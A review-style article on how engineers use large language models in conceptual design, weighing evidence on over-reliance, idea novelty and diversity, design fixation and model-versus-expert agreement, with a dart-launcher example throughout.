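# Large language models as assistants in conceptual engineering design: the evidence on over-reliance

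## What conceptual design is, and why over-reliance might matter there

Conceptual design is the early phase of an engineering project, when a team decides what a product must do and chooses a working principle for doing it. The team treats that principle as settled when it later produces detailed drawings, calculates strength and plans production. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, engineers and engineering students have begun to use large language models, AI systems that produce text, as assistants in conceptual design. One worry is that designers may over-rely on these models, accepting advice that is wrong or worse than their own answer would have been.

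### From a brief to a concept

A small task, building a device that launches a foam dart as far as possible, can illustrate the whole conceptual design phase. Participants in a hackathon described in a later section worked on this same task.

The team starts with the requirements, meaning what the device must achieve and within what limits. "As far as possible" sets no target distance, and the brief leaves other requirements open too. The team still needs to know whether it may alter the dart, whether the best shot or the average of ten counts, how much the launcher may weigh, and whether a child must be able to hold it safely. Each answer affects which designs are acceptable.

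The team next defines the device's functions, which describe what it has to do without naming any part. A launcher must store energy, release it on command, pass it to the dart and point the dart in a chosen direction. For each function, the team lists principles, which are physical ways to perform it. To store energy, the launcher could use stretched rubber, a compressed spring, a tank of pressurised air, a raised weight or a pair of spinning flywheels. The team then combines one principle per function into a concept. For example, a bicycle pump fills a bottle with air, a valve opens, and the air drives the dart down a plastic tube. Engineers call generating such concepts ideation.

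The team then selects a concept, commonly by scoring each one against weighted criteria. Suppose pressurised air gets 5 out of 5 for expected distance and 2 for ease of building, while a rubber slingshot gets 3 and 5. Air wins by 4.1 to 3.6 if distance carries 70% of the weight, but the slingshot wins by 4.2 to 3.2 if distance carries 40%. Nobody has built anything yet, so both the scores and the weights are matters of judgement.

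Authors define the limits of conceptual design differently. *Generative large language models in engineering design* (Chiarello, Barandoni and colleagues, 2024) treats problem definition as a separate phase, followed by conceptual design, embodiment design (which gives the concept its shape and main dimensions) and detailed design. In practice, problem definition and conceptual design overlap. A designer who considers a slingshot as a concept, for example, has to ask how hard the user can pull, and the answer becomes a new requirement. The broader sense of conceptual design, which includes writing requirements, therefore fits the work better.

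### What designers hand to a language model

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, based on the text so far. Developers train it on very large collections of text such as Wikipedia, books and web pages. The training program hides a word or part of a word, the model predicts it, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer more probable. Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues explain in *Opportunities for Large Language Models and Discourse in Engineering Design* (2023) that further training on instructions brings the responses closer to what the user wants. Training a model to predict text directly rewards plausible wording, but it rewards sound engineering only to the extent that the two coincide in the training material. Developers can narrow the gap between plausible wording and sound engineering by connecting the model to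 a calculator, a programming language or a simulation.

Göpfert and colleagues argue that design is at its core an argument in words, which would make a text system relevant to engineering. Calculations and simulations inform the argument, but somebody must first decide what is worth calculating. They suggest that if bicycle makers settle on a standard aerodynamic tube shape, the proposal probably came from background knowledge and reasoning, since no numerical optimisation would have produced it unprompted.

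For the dart launcher, a designer might ask a model for twenty ways to throw a dart, for requirements that the brief omits, for a barrel material, or for a comparison of air with rubber. Chiarello and colleagues searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of 15,355 papers on engineering design for the verbs, and their objects, that people use on social media to describe what ChatGPT does. In conceptual design, the matches included generating creative ideas, evaluating needs and novelty, and describing specifications. Across all design phases, evaluation tasks appeared in 43% of the papers and generation tasks in 18%. These counts reflect what design researchers write about, and engineers may delegate different tasks. Still, they suggest that much design work consists of judging, and a model's bad judgement at the selection stage can lead a designer to discard the best concept.

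Research on these uses is recent. Baker, Rafferty and Price (2025), in *Large Language Models in Mechanical Engineering*, reviewed 66 studies, more than two-thirds of them from 2024, and found the applications concentrated in conceptual design and computer-aided design. The studies most often used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, so findings about language models in this literature often come from models that newer ones have since replaced.

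### Why errors are hard to catch at this stage

Suppose a model recommends a launch angle of 45 degrees and a stiffer spring for a foam dart launcher. It cites the textbook formula for range on level ground, v² sin(2θ)/g, where v is the launch speed, θ the angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 metres per second, the formula gives about 41 metres. The algebra is right and the explanation reads well, but the formula ignores air resistance, which greatly affects a light foam dart. The real dart falls well short, the best angle is below 45 degrees, and extra speed adds less distance than the formula predicts. A designer who knows some ballistics will spot the omission at once, but the explanation contains nothing that would alert anyone else to it.

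The loose brief makes this worse, because a proposal cannot violate a requirement that the brief leaves out. If the brief does not say that the launcher must work ten times in a row, a concept with a fragile trigger passes every check.

A conceptual design problem also usually has several acceptable answers, so a reviewer cannot check a concept against an answer key. For example, repeated runs of *AlphaJet*, an automated system for conceptual aircraft design (Kriuk, 2026), produced noticeably different tail arrangements for the same mission, because distinct configurations could meet it about equally well. An unfamiliar tail or launcher may be a mistake or another good solution, and a reviewer cannot tell which from its unfamiliarity alone.

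Feedback also comes late. Tan, Otto and Wood (2017), in *A Comparison of Design Decisions Made Early and Late in Development*, studied two programmes for uncrewed aircraft at a large aerospace firm over seven years. They used change requests, failure reports and interviews with engineers to trace 58 design defects, each of which meant a missed requirement, to the decisions that caused them. Many came from requirements that contradicted one another, such as a payload too heavy for the chosen range. Engineers found few of the earliest errors before the firm froze the concept, and found most of the rest only during building and testing. The firm left nine of the 58 defects uncorrected because of the cost. These programmes predate language models, so the errors were human, but engineers who followed bad advice from a model would face the same slow feedback.

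### Do early decisions fix 80% of the cost?

Late discovery matters more when early choices are hard to reverse. Design papers often open with the claim that the first decisions fix about 80% of a product's lifetime cost. Kriuk repeats this claim for aircraft and adds that those decisions take less than 5% of the engineering hours, but cites no source for either figure. The 80% figure is old and has very little data behind it, and writers tend to conflate its two versions.

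One version concerns only manufacturing cost. Ulrich and Pearson (1993), in *Does Product Design Really Determine 80% of Manufacturing Cost?*, traced the references back. A widely used textbook gave 70% and relied on a magazine article, which relied on an internal study at Ford. When they tracked that study down, a Ford employee called it "just an informal survey" and advised against basing much on it. Another common reference led to Rolls-Royce, where engineers had examined 2,000 part drawings and found that 80% of the opportunities to cut cost required a change to the part's design. That figure is a share of savings opportunities, not a share of cost. Labro (2006), in *Is a focus on collaborative product development warranted*, surveyed the literature and still found only anecdotal evidence.

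Ulrich and Pearson also took apart 18 drip coffee makers that did the same job and estimated what each would cost to make in six imagined plants, well run or badly run, in countries with low, medium or high costs. Differences in design affected the cost slightly less than differences between plants. The most expensive model would cost an estimated $14.54 to make in a badly run plant in a high-cost country. Moving production to an equally badly run plant in a low-cost country lowered the estimate to $9.73, and adopting a competitor's cheaper design without moving lowered it to $9.72. Both design and the decisions that came after it therefore had a large effect on cost. The result depends on the plants they assumed, and design had the larger effect when the range of plants was narrower.

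The lifetime version adds development, operation and maintenance, and it seems to come from American defence procurement. In 1975 Robert Judson, an adjunct professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, told a congressional hearing that prematurely specified concepts, technologies, preliminary designs and performance requirements "represent 80 to 90 percent of ultimate program costs". Acquisition Talk's blog post *Why the defense industry competes for “required” systems* (2021) reproduces the testimony. The passage it quotes gives no data for the figure. Judson was complaining about a procurement practice in which officials settled these matters before any contractor could challenge them.

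Later sources present the figure as a curve. NASA's systems engineering handbook includes one that shows life-cycle costs getting "locked in" early. In a mailing-list post, *IET Complex Systems Safety Fct File*, Jones (2022) traced another from a British safety guide to the handbook of the International Council on Systems Engineering, and from there to a 1993 item credited to the Defense Acquisition University. The citation was little more than a caption, and he could not find the document behind it. A related "15/85 rule" in *Implementation Projects* is based on project teams' perceptions of when they made their decisions.

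There are also reasons to doubt that costs set this early stay set. Acquisition Talk's *Are 80 percent of lifecycle costs predestined by PDR?* (2020) cites the economist Armen Alchian, whose models of wartime aircraft production missed actual costs by 25% on average, even in hindsight. It seems unlikely that the costs of a programme lasting decades could be settled before full-scale development begins. Even when a cost is set early, a better decision would not always have avoided it. Ulrich and Pearson give the example of an electrical component that must contain gold for physical reasons. The design commits the firm to buying gold, but the designer had no cheaper option.

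The aerospace study by Tan and colleagues comes closest to a measurement, though of development effort rather than lifetime cost. For each phase, they used the number of work activities, the share that led to a defect, and a multiplier for the rework a defect required. Expected effort is the planned work plus the probable rework, so the concept phase comes to 17 + (17 × 0.59 × 13.0), or about 147 units.

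| Phase | Activities | Share with a defect | Rework multiplier | Share of expected effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the concept freeze | 17 | 59% | 13.0 | 33.5% |
| From concept freeze to design freeze | 75 | 28% | 7.4 | 52.7% |
| From design freeze to production go-ahead | 27 | 22% | 2.9 | 10.1% |
| After production go-ahead | 16 | 0% | 1.0 | 3.7% |

Tan and colleagues add the first two rows, get 86%, and conclude that the 80% rule holds. But the second row covers the long period of engineering after the team has chosen its concept. Conceptual design alone accounts for about a third, which is still a large share for 17 of 135 activities. The study covers one firm, and it gives inconsistent figures for how much more an early error costs to fix. The figure is five times as much in the abstract and thirteen times in the conclusion.

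There is some evidence for the direction of the claim, but almost none for the figure of 80% of lifetime cost. The concern about over-reliance depends only on a poor concept being expensive to undo once a team has built on it, not on that figure. How expensive it is varies with the product. A team can rebuild a dart launcher in an afternoon, but an aircraft firm that has chosen the wrong payload can't correct its design that quickly.

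### Reliance, trust and their neighbours

Reliance means acting on the model's advice, whether the advice is good or bad. A designer who switches from rubber to flywheels on a model's advice has relied on it. If her rubber launcher would have thrown the dart farther, she over-relied, because the advice was worse than what she would have done alone. Under-reliance means rejecting good advice, as when she keeps the barrel at 45 degrees despite the model's correct advice to lower it.

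The definition of over-reliance uses two standards that can conflict: whether an expert would accept the advice, and whether the advice is better than what the user would have produced alone. A beginner who follows mediocre advice may end up with a better launcher than they could have designed themselves, even though an expert would have rejected that advice. How researchers measure over-reliance, which a later section covers, depends partly on which standard they choose.

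Trust is the belief that the model is dependable, and a designer's behaviour may not match that belief. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what she did. Our designer may doubt the flywheels but build them anyway because the deadline is tomorrow, or she may think highly of the model and still fire ten test shots before she commits.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a designer's test shots might favour rubber over flywheels, but she explains the results away because the model recommended flywheels. Or the model's review of her air launcher might mention a weak trigger but not a leaking seal, so she never checks the seal. Automation bias can cause over-reliance, but so can haste or ignorance of the subject.

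Design fixation means sticking to an example or a first idea so that other solutions go unexplored. If the first concept a designer sees is a slingshot and her next six are all slingshots, she is fixated, whether the first one came from a language model, a textbook or her own childhood. The example need not be a bad one. Fixation differs from over-reliance in that it concerns the alternatives she never considers rather than the advice she accepts.

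### The argument in five premises

The argument for concern consists of five claims. The first four lead to a harm, and the fifth offers a remedy. The claims must all hold for similar people doing similar tasks. If students defer to a model on a classroom exercise and experts miss errors in a long specification, those two findings do not show that practising engineers defer to errors they cannot see.

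1. *Models' output departs from expert practice*, meaning what experienced engineers do or choose on the same task. To test this, researchers must give experts and models the same brief and compare the answers. They must also judge the differences on merit, since a departure may be an improvement and experts disagree among themselves. Any such result belongs to the model tested and may not hold for its successor.

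2. *The departures are hard to see because the text is fluent.* Chiarello and colleagues raise this possibility when they warn that the well-formatted and persuasive output of models adds to the risk, particularly for less experienced designers. A test would put known errors in front of reviewers and count how many they find. To show that fluency is to blame, it would also have to present the same errors in rough prose. Otherwise they may simply be difficult errors.

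3. *Designers defer to the model.* Evidence here means a record of what designers would have chosen without the advice, set against what they chose with it, when the researchers know whether the advice was good. Following good advice does not count against anyone.

4. *Deferring makes designs or designers worse.* For designs, the natural comparison is with people who work on the same task without a model, preferably on things they have built and tested. For designers, the test comes later, when they work alone again. The two outcomes can diverge: a student may hand in a better launcher and learn less from it.

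5. *Human oversight can prevent this.* Oversight means a person with the competence, time and authority to check, change or reject what the model proposes. To support the premise, a study must compare the same work with and without the check, and count the good advice that reviewers threw out and the hours they spent as well as the errors they caught.

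## How good and how varied the models' ideas are

Much of the research on the first premise, that models' output departs from expert practice, compares models' concepts with people's. Most of those people were crowd workers or students, so the results may not show how models differ from experienced engineers.

### Quality belongs to a concept, diversity to a set

Researchers usually rate each concept on novelty (how unusual it is), usefulness (how well it serves the need) and feasibility (whether someone could build it). A rubber slingshot that launches a foam dart is useful and feasible but hardly novel, while a launcher that pushes the dart with sound waves is novel but would probably not work. Diversity measures how much the concepts in a set differ from one another. A list of twenty good slingshot designs has almost no diversity, so a designer learns little from it after the first few.

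The usual measure of diversity is mean pairwise distance. A set of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the measure averages the distance d(i, j) over all of them:

D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ d(i, j), counting each pair once.

D is the average distance between pairs of ideas, and four ideas make six pairs. If all four are slingshots and every pair is 0.2 apart, D is 0.2. Now suppose the set has two slingshots, an air launcher and a flywheel launcher. If the slingshots are 0.2 apart and the other five pairs are 0.8 apart, D is (0.2 + 5 × 0.8) / 6 = 0.7. D would be 0.8 if all six pairs were 0.8 apart, so the second slingshot lowers it by only 0.1. A set can therefore have a fairly high average and still contain near-duplicates.

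The distances normally come from text embeddings. A program turns each description into a list of several hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two ideas is then one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. Some researchers also calculate the volume of the convex hull, the space that a set of ideas encloses.

### What text distance leaves out

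An embedding represents a whole description as one list of numbers, so the similarity between two embeddings reflects wording and accessories as well as the working principle. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives two examples. Two people suggested, in different words, eating plenty of fruit every day, and their ideas had a similarity of only 0.37. A model suggested a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, which scored 0.71, largely because both came with sensors, tracking and an app. Text distance may exaggerate how much more diverse people's ideas are than models', because people phrase the same idea in many ways and models describe different ideas in similar words.

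In *StructSim*, Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) compared embeddings with the judgement of 12 people with engineering experience. Each participant saw an idea and two variants of it, and chose the variant closer to the original. The variants kept or changed the core mechanism, the parts that carry it out, or a supporting function. Embeddings agreed with the participants' majority choice 51% to 56% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. A measure that first splits each idea into purpose, mechanism and implementation agreed 87% of the time. The researchers also used each kind of measure to pick the ten ideas that would add most to an existing set of 40. Participants rated the embedding's picks 2.12 out of 5 for novelty and the other measure's picks 3.37.

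The overall figure understates how well embeddings recognize mechanisms. When both variants changed the parts but only one kept the core mechanism, a standard OpenAI embedding was correct 94% of the time. Its accuracy was about 80% when the wrong variant shared the original's parts or supporting function, but only 3% to 5% when both variants kept the core mechanism and the correct choice depended on a finer difference. Text distance can therefore often detect a change of working principle, but small differences between two diversity scores deserve little weight.

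### GPT-3 and GPT-4 against crowd workers

In *Generative Pre-Trained Transformer for Design Concept Generation*, Zhu and Luo (2021) used the early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 to write design concepts, but did not compare these with concepts written by people. One GPT-2 answer to the problem of dirty public toilets began with a self-disinfecting seat and ended by inviting users to donate old clothes to the toilet's maintenance.

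In *Conceptual Design Generation Using Large Language Models*, Ma, McComb and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3's solutions with people's on 12 design tasks. The human solutions came from an earlier study, which had collected 100 per task from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. The researchers asked a version of GPT-3 (davinci-003) for 100 solutions to each task. Two specialists in design theory rated solutions to three of the tasks for feasibility, usefulness and novelty, each from 0 to 2. The three tasks were a travel exercise device, a new way to measure the passage of time, and a device that spreads a light coating of powder. On all three, GPT-3's solutions scored higher than the human ones for feasibility and usefulness and lower for novelty, and every difference was statistically significant.

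The two raters often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was above 0.41 in only 4 of 18 comparisons and between 0.21 and 0.41 in the other 14. Some scores also look strange. One crowd worker answered the time-measuring task with a zip-line lead for a dog. It received 0 for feasibility, 0 for usefulness and the full 2 for novelty, so a solution could apparently score well on novelty by ignoring the task.

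The rubric also defined novelty partly in relation to the other solutions in the set, which mixes it with diversity. GPT-3 could therefore lose marks for repeating itself as well as for proposing something familiar. Ma and colleagues had requested all 100 of its solutions at once, whereas the crowd's solutions came from many separate people. After the first few, GPT-3 often produced the same solutions with different adjectives.

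The embeddings gave a less clear result than the raters' scores. The human sets enclosed a larger volume on average, 0.294 against 0.259, but GPT-3's sets were larger on four of the 12 tasks. One of those was the exercise device, where the raters had scored GPT-3 lower on novelty. Adding the word "novel" to the prompt reduced GPT-3's average volume to 0.186.

In 2024, Ma, Grandi and colleagues followed this up with GPT-4, focusing on diversity, in *Do Large Language Models Produce Diverse Design Concepts?* They kept five of the tasks and split the 100 human solutions for each into two sets of 50. GPT-4 produced 50 solutions per task under each of 16 conditions, or 4,000 in all.

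Eight conditions varied two sampling settings, temperature and top-P. Temperature controls how readily the model picks a less likely next word. Top-P limits the choice to the most likely words, up to a chosen total probability. Neither setting had a consistent effect on the variety of ideas, though users often raise them for that purpose. The default of 1 for both gave the most diverse sets of ideas, and the highest combination produced incoherent text.

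The other eight conditions varied the prompt, which made more difference. Opening with "You are a design expert" had little effect, but describing the expert as excellent at far-fetched ideas raised diversity considerably. The words "novel" and "creative" worked slightly better than "unique" and "diverse". With GPT-3, "novel" had done worst and "unique" best, so a wording that helps with one model may not help with its successor.

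The best-performing prompt asked GPT-4 to expand each finished solution and explain its reasoning and assumptions. Its higher diversity score may not mean that the ideas were more varied. The prompt added detail to 50 existing concepts and probably left most of their working principles unchanged, but an embedding-based measure could still count the added detail as diversity.

Human solutions remained more diverse than GPT-4's on all five tasks, under every setting and, on average, under every prompt. The overlap between the two sets varied by task. Ma and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. It correctly labelled 16 of 20 human solutions for a milk frother but only 5 of 20 for the exercise device, labelling the other 15 as GPT-4's. Its training data contained four GPT-4 solutions for every human one, which would have biased it towards that error.

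### Have newer models closed the novelty gap?

A later comparison found that GPT-4's ideas were rated only slightly less novel than students' ideas. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared 200 ideas from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 with 200 that MBA students had written in 2021 for a physical product costing college students $50 or less. About 20 people of college age rated each idea for novelty, and the students' ideas averaged 41% of the maximum, against 36% to 37% for GPT-4's. GPT-4 did better on how likely people said they were to buy the product. Its ideas averaged 46.4% with a plain prompt and 49.3% when the prompt included six successful earlier ideas, compared with 40.4% for the students' ideas. GPT-4 had written 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas.

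In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) found that later models had overtaken people on originality. They asked 140 online participants and seven models, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to propose new features for ten everyday products, such as a backpack, a desk and a car. In one condition, participants identified an unmet need and addressed it. In the other, they received a random source of inspiration, such as a cactus or a hospital, and had to apply one of its properties to the product. The models received matched instructions.

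The study collected 1,400 ideas from people and 1,400 from models. To remove differences in style, the researchers had o3 rewrite every idea as a one- or two-sentence description that did not mention the source. They then recruited about 1,000 members of the public to score the ideas from 1 to 5, with roughly ten people scoring each idea.

People averaged 2.57 for originality when they worked from a need, and every model scored higher. A random source raised the human average to 2.93, but o3 reached 3.83 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 3.76. Of the seven models, only Llama 3.3 70B did not score reliably higher than people when given a random source. The raters also found the models' ideas more useful and more worth investing in, and the human ideas more feasible. Random sources did not help the models on average, and they helped o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 only when the source was remote from the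 product.

When ideas started from a random source, the most original tenth of human ideas were about as original as the models' most original tenth, but scored much lower for usefulness. One participant, given a pickle, proposed a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed, which scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness. People tended to copy how a source looks or feels, while models tended to copy how it works. For example, people used a cactus's thorns to keep thieves off a backpack, while models used its spines to collect drinking water from the air. This pattern is based on the first author's own coding of the ideas. When ideas started from a need, which is closer to ordinary engineering, the most original human ideas were less original than the models' but about as useful and feasible.

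In the public's ratings of single ideas, newer models have more than closed the novelty gap. Better models may not explain the whole change, because Liu and colleagues asked for novel features, while the basic prompt in the 2023 study asked only for solutions. Raters also tend to score more original ideas as less feasible. Across the 2,800 ideas, the correlation between the two ratings was −0.74, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. GPT-3 was ahead on feasibility and behind on novelty, while the newer models are ahead on novelty and behind on feasibility, so part of the gain in novelty may have come by giving up some feasibility. Members of the public also can't easily tell whether spines on a backpack would collect a cupful of water or a few drops, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that experts might rate the ideas differently.

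Diversity has improved too, though less evenly. Terwiesch and colleagues gave the student task to later models and scored 100 ideas from each for diversity. The score is one minus the ideas' average similarity, so a higher score means more diverse ideas.

| Source of the ideas | Release of the model | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| MBA students | – | 0.773 |
| Four models, 25 ideas each | – | 0.763 |
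| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 0.756 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 | February 2025 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 0.752 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | June 2024 | 0.682 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | March 2023 | 0.585 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 0.495 |

No single model produced ideas as varied as the students', but a mixture of four models came close enough that the difference was not statistically significant. Newer models were not always more varied. The January 2025 model o3-mini came last, with a disproportionate number of desk organisers. Wording explains only a little of the gap in variety between GPT-4 and the students. When Terwiesch and colleagues had a model rephrase all 400 original ideas, 80% to 90% of the gap remained.

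Deng and colleagues got more diverse ideas from GPT-4o than from people by combining two prompting techniques. They asked for fitness products and gave the model the personas of randomly chosen ordinary people, such as a college student who loves Zumba. They also had it write short titles first, revise them to differ more from one another, and only then expand them. They measured diversity by comparing the ideas' meanings without embeddings. They repeated the work with the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to check that the conclusions did not depend on one model. The remaining gap in diversity therefore depends heavily on how people prompt the model, and a designer who just types "give me twenty ideas" would not get this benefit.

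### Do models fixate?

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, argue that generative models also show design fixation. They adapt a definition of human fixation to describe a state in which a model explores only part of the possible designs because of "unconscious bias stemming from technical aspects and human factors". The technical aspects are unbalanced training data and the model's structure, and the human factors include badly written prompts.

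In one experiment, ten novice designers aged 20 to 26 had half an hour to design innovative office chairs with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and the image generator Midjourney. They submitted 96 designs. One participant wanted a soft, cosy chair on the theme of a cloud, but ChatGPT kept describing sleek technology offices. Another asked for a design based on bamboo and got an "ergonomic structure". The researchers compared ChatGPT's descriptions with those of 105 office chairs from the Red Dot design contest. They report that 67.4% of the distinct keywords in ChatGPT's descriptions were unique to that set, compared with 78.2% for the contest entries, and take this as a sign that the human work was more diverse.

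The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. The two sets share the same 86 keywords, so the percentages differ only because ChatGPT's set has 266 keywords in total and Red Dot's has 398. The contest texts have the larger vocabulary, perhaps because the descriptions are longer or because many separate design teams wrote them. Seven of the ten participants said they had noticed repetition from ChatGPT, and eight said so of Midjourney, but the interviewers had asked them directly whether they had. The experiment also lacks the usual test for human fixation, in which one group sees an example and another does not, so it documents repetitive output without showing what caused it.

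Deng and colleagues give a clearer account by separating repetition within a conversation from repetition between conversations. Within a conversation, early ideas influence later ones because the model continues from the text so far. If an early fitness idea includes a sensor and progress tracking, later ideas are more likely to include them too. This is close to fixation as defined earlier, since a first idea keeps other solutions from appearing. A later section describes a model that repeatedly produced one launcher concept in a similar way. "Fixation" here describes only a pattern in the output and doesn't imply habit or reluctance in the model.

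Lists of ideas from separate conversations also resemble one another, even though the conversations share no first idea, because every answer comes from the same learned probabilities. People, by contrast, draw on different experience. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) calls this similarity among the models' lists the "model-scale analog" of design fixation, with the training data in the role of the example. "Convergence" would be a better term, because in human fixation an example displaces ideas that the person would otherwise have had, whereas here the common answer is the most probable one.

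The choice of word matters because the remedies differ. Starting a new conversation removes the influence of earlier ideas but doesn't change the underlying probabilities. Personas make ideas from separate conversations differ more, but Deng and colleagues found that they increase repetition within each conversation, since the persona stays in the text throughout. Writing short titles first leaves less early text to influence later ideas.

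### Is a narrower set worse for the designer?

A designer usually takes one concept forward, so she may not mind if the others resemble one another. Terwiesch and colleagues point out that success in product development depends on the best idea, not the average one. The best idea improves with the number of ideas, their average quality and how much their quality varies. Variety in subject matter helps only if it leads to a better idea.

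In their data, the students' extra variety brought little benefit of that kind. GPT-4's ideas were far more alike than the students' but varied about as much in quality. The more a student's idea differed from the closest GPT-4 idea, the less likely people were to say they would buy it. The study measured purchase intentions for cheap consumer products, so the finding may not apply to concepts that have to work under load or in flight.

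Diversity matters more when concepts can fail together for a reason nobody foresees. Suppose five dart launchers use five different principles, each with an independent 30% chance of reaching the required distance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If a model instead proposes five variants of one better principle with a 50% chance, and the variants succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 50%. The diverse set is therefore better if the team can build and test all five. But if the team has to pick one without testing and can't tell them apart, its chance of success is 30% with the diverse set and 50% with the narrow one. Teams in conceptual design often have to choose before they can test, which weakens the case for diversity unless they judge concepts well.

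A designer may also want a list to stimulate her own thinking, which is the main reason Ma and colleagues value diverse sets. Twenty slingshots won't prompt her to think of compressed air. If competing firms all ask similar models, each may get a better product while the market ends up with fewer kinds of product. Generating many more ideas can help. Terwiesch and colleagues found that going from 100 to 1,000 ideas brought a model's coverage close to the students', but somebody then has to read and judge them all.

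These comparisons also overstate the variety of one engineer's ideas and understate their feasibility, because the human solutions come from a crowd. Fifty crowd solutions draw on many people's experience, whereas an engineer working alone would repeat herself too. Deng and colleagues cite research suggesting that experts are especially prone to fixation. A fair test of diversity for one designer would compare her list with the output of a single conversation with a model. GPT-3's solutions were more feasible than those of paid crowd workers with no particular training, but an engineer who has built and tested launchers would be much harder to beat.

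## Where models' choices differ from experts' choices

When choosing among concepts, a designer may ask a model which material to use, how to rate each concept, how well a prototype would work or which version users would like. Researchers usually test such advice by comparing the model's answers with experts' answers. But experts often disagree, so a model whose answers differ from those of a group of experts is not necessarily wrong.

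### How well experts agree with one another

Suppose ten engineers score stretched rubber as an energy store for the dart launcher, from 0 to 10. If all ten give it a 5 and a model gives it an 8, the model is 3 points from every engineer, which is a clear departure from expert practice. Now suppose five engineers give it a 2 because they assume the launcher will sit in the sun, five give it an 8, and the model gives it a 5. The model is again 3 points from every engineer, but this is not a clear departure, because each engineer is on average 3.3 points from the other nine. The model is closer to the engineers than they are to one another.

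A fair standard for a model is how closely experts agree with one another. Researchers can measure this by leaving out one expert at a time and comparing that expert's answers with those of the others. They can then compare the model's answers with those of the same group. A model that matches the group as closely as the left-out expert does gives typical expert answers, though these may still be bad because experts can share a mistake.

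Raw percentages of agreement also need a correction for luck. If two engineers sort 100 concepts into "build" and "drop", and each puts 80 in the first pile, they would agree on about 68 by chance: 64 that both would build and 4 that both would drop. Suppose they actually agree on 76. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, gives

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

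A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 76% can be weak agreement.

People may hardly agree on broad questions of quality. In *Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026), four professors and four senior students rated concept drawings after a short briefing but no joint practice. The reliability of the panel's average score was 0.157 in one phase and 0.208 in the other, where 1 would mean that the judges' disagreements added no noise. The standard formula for estimating a single judge's reliability from a panel's gives 0.02 to 0.03. A model's disagreement with this panel would therefore be almost no evidence about the quality of the model's judgement.

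Models also disagree with one another, even when the grading rubric includes written thresholds. *MechFoundry* (2026) used two panels of models, one running Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and the other OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to grade engineering simulations. The rubric included checks such as whether a material's stiffness was within three times its typical value. The panels gave the same grade in 47% to 59% of the sessions, with a kappa of 0.19 to 0.25.

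Models and experts agree much more closely on narrow visual questions. In *Text-to-CadQuery* (2025), two doctoral students with experience of computer-aided design judged whether pairs of images showed the same part. Models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. In *Design Creativity Bench* (2026), reviewers chose which of two pairs of interface designs was more alike, and any two reviewers agreed 85% of the time on average. A panel of six models matched the reviewers' pooled choice 86.8% of the time. The higher figure doesn't show that the models did better than the reviewers, because pooling evens out individual differences, which makes a pooled choice easier to match than one person's.

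Results can also differ between two tasks in the same study. *TO-Agents* (2026) compared an AI judge with four people who scored structural shapes from 1 to 5 on how well the shapes matched what a designer wanted. On one task, the AI judge agreed with people somewhat less than they agreed with one another, but within a comparable range. The other task was a cantilever beam that was supposed to branch attractively, and 89% of the AI judge's scores for it fell between 2 and 4. The AI judge often gave a 3 to designs that people had given a 2, which would make poor concepts harder to spot.

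### Choosing a material

The most direct comparison with practising professionals concerns material selection. Grandi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Material Selection*, surveyed 136 people with experience of selecting materials, such as design engineers and materials scientists. Respondents scored nine materials from 0 to 10 in each of 16 scenarios, which paired four products (a kitchen utensil grip, a spacecraft component, an underwater component and a sports helmet) with four requirements (light, strong, heat resistant and corrosion resistant). Many skipped questions, but the survey produced 10,544 scores, about 73 per material in each scenario.

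Jain, Grandi and colleagues (2024) released the survey in *MSEval* as a public dataset for testing other models. It contains 138 sets of responses, 67 of them complete, and each respondent's years of experience. They deliberately made the questions ambiguous, so respondents had to supply the unstated requirements. An engineer who pictures a whisk and one who pictures oven tongs can give the same material different scores, and both can be right. Some of the disagreement among the experts therefore comes from the survey's design.

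Grandi and colleagues gave the same scenarios to a January 2024 version of GPT-4, the open model Mixtral, and MechGPT, a model with extra training on the mechanics of materials. They measured the divergence in two ways. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's score and each expert's score, whichever is higher. The z-score keeps the direction:

z = (model's score − experts' average) / experts' standard deviation.

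When the researchers asked about one material at a time, the mean absolute error was 2.95 for GPT-4, 3.02 for MechGPT and 3.24 for Mixtral. The average z-scores were 0.45, 0.18 and 0.72, respectively. A z-score of 0.5 means that the model scored the material half a standard deviation above the experts' average.

It is hard to judge whether an error of about 3 on a ten-point scale is large, because Grandi and colleagues do not report how far one expert's scores were from the others'. The launcher example shows that a gap of 3 can mean either a clear departure or a typical answer. Anyone could calculate the missing figure from the public dataset. The paper also describes the models as scoring materials 3 points above the experts, which confuses the two measures, since an absolute error has no direction. The experts' scores for a given material had a standard deviation of about 3 points across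 all the scenarios, so an average z-score of 0.45 suggests that the models' scores were too high by perhaps 1.4 points at most.

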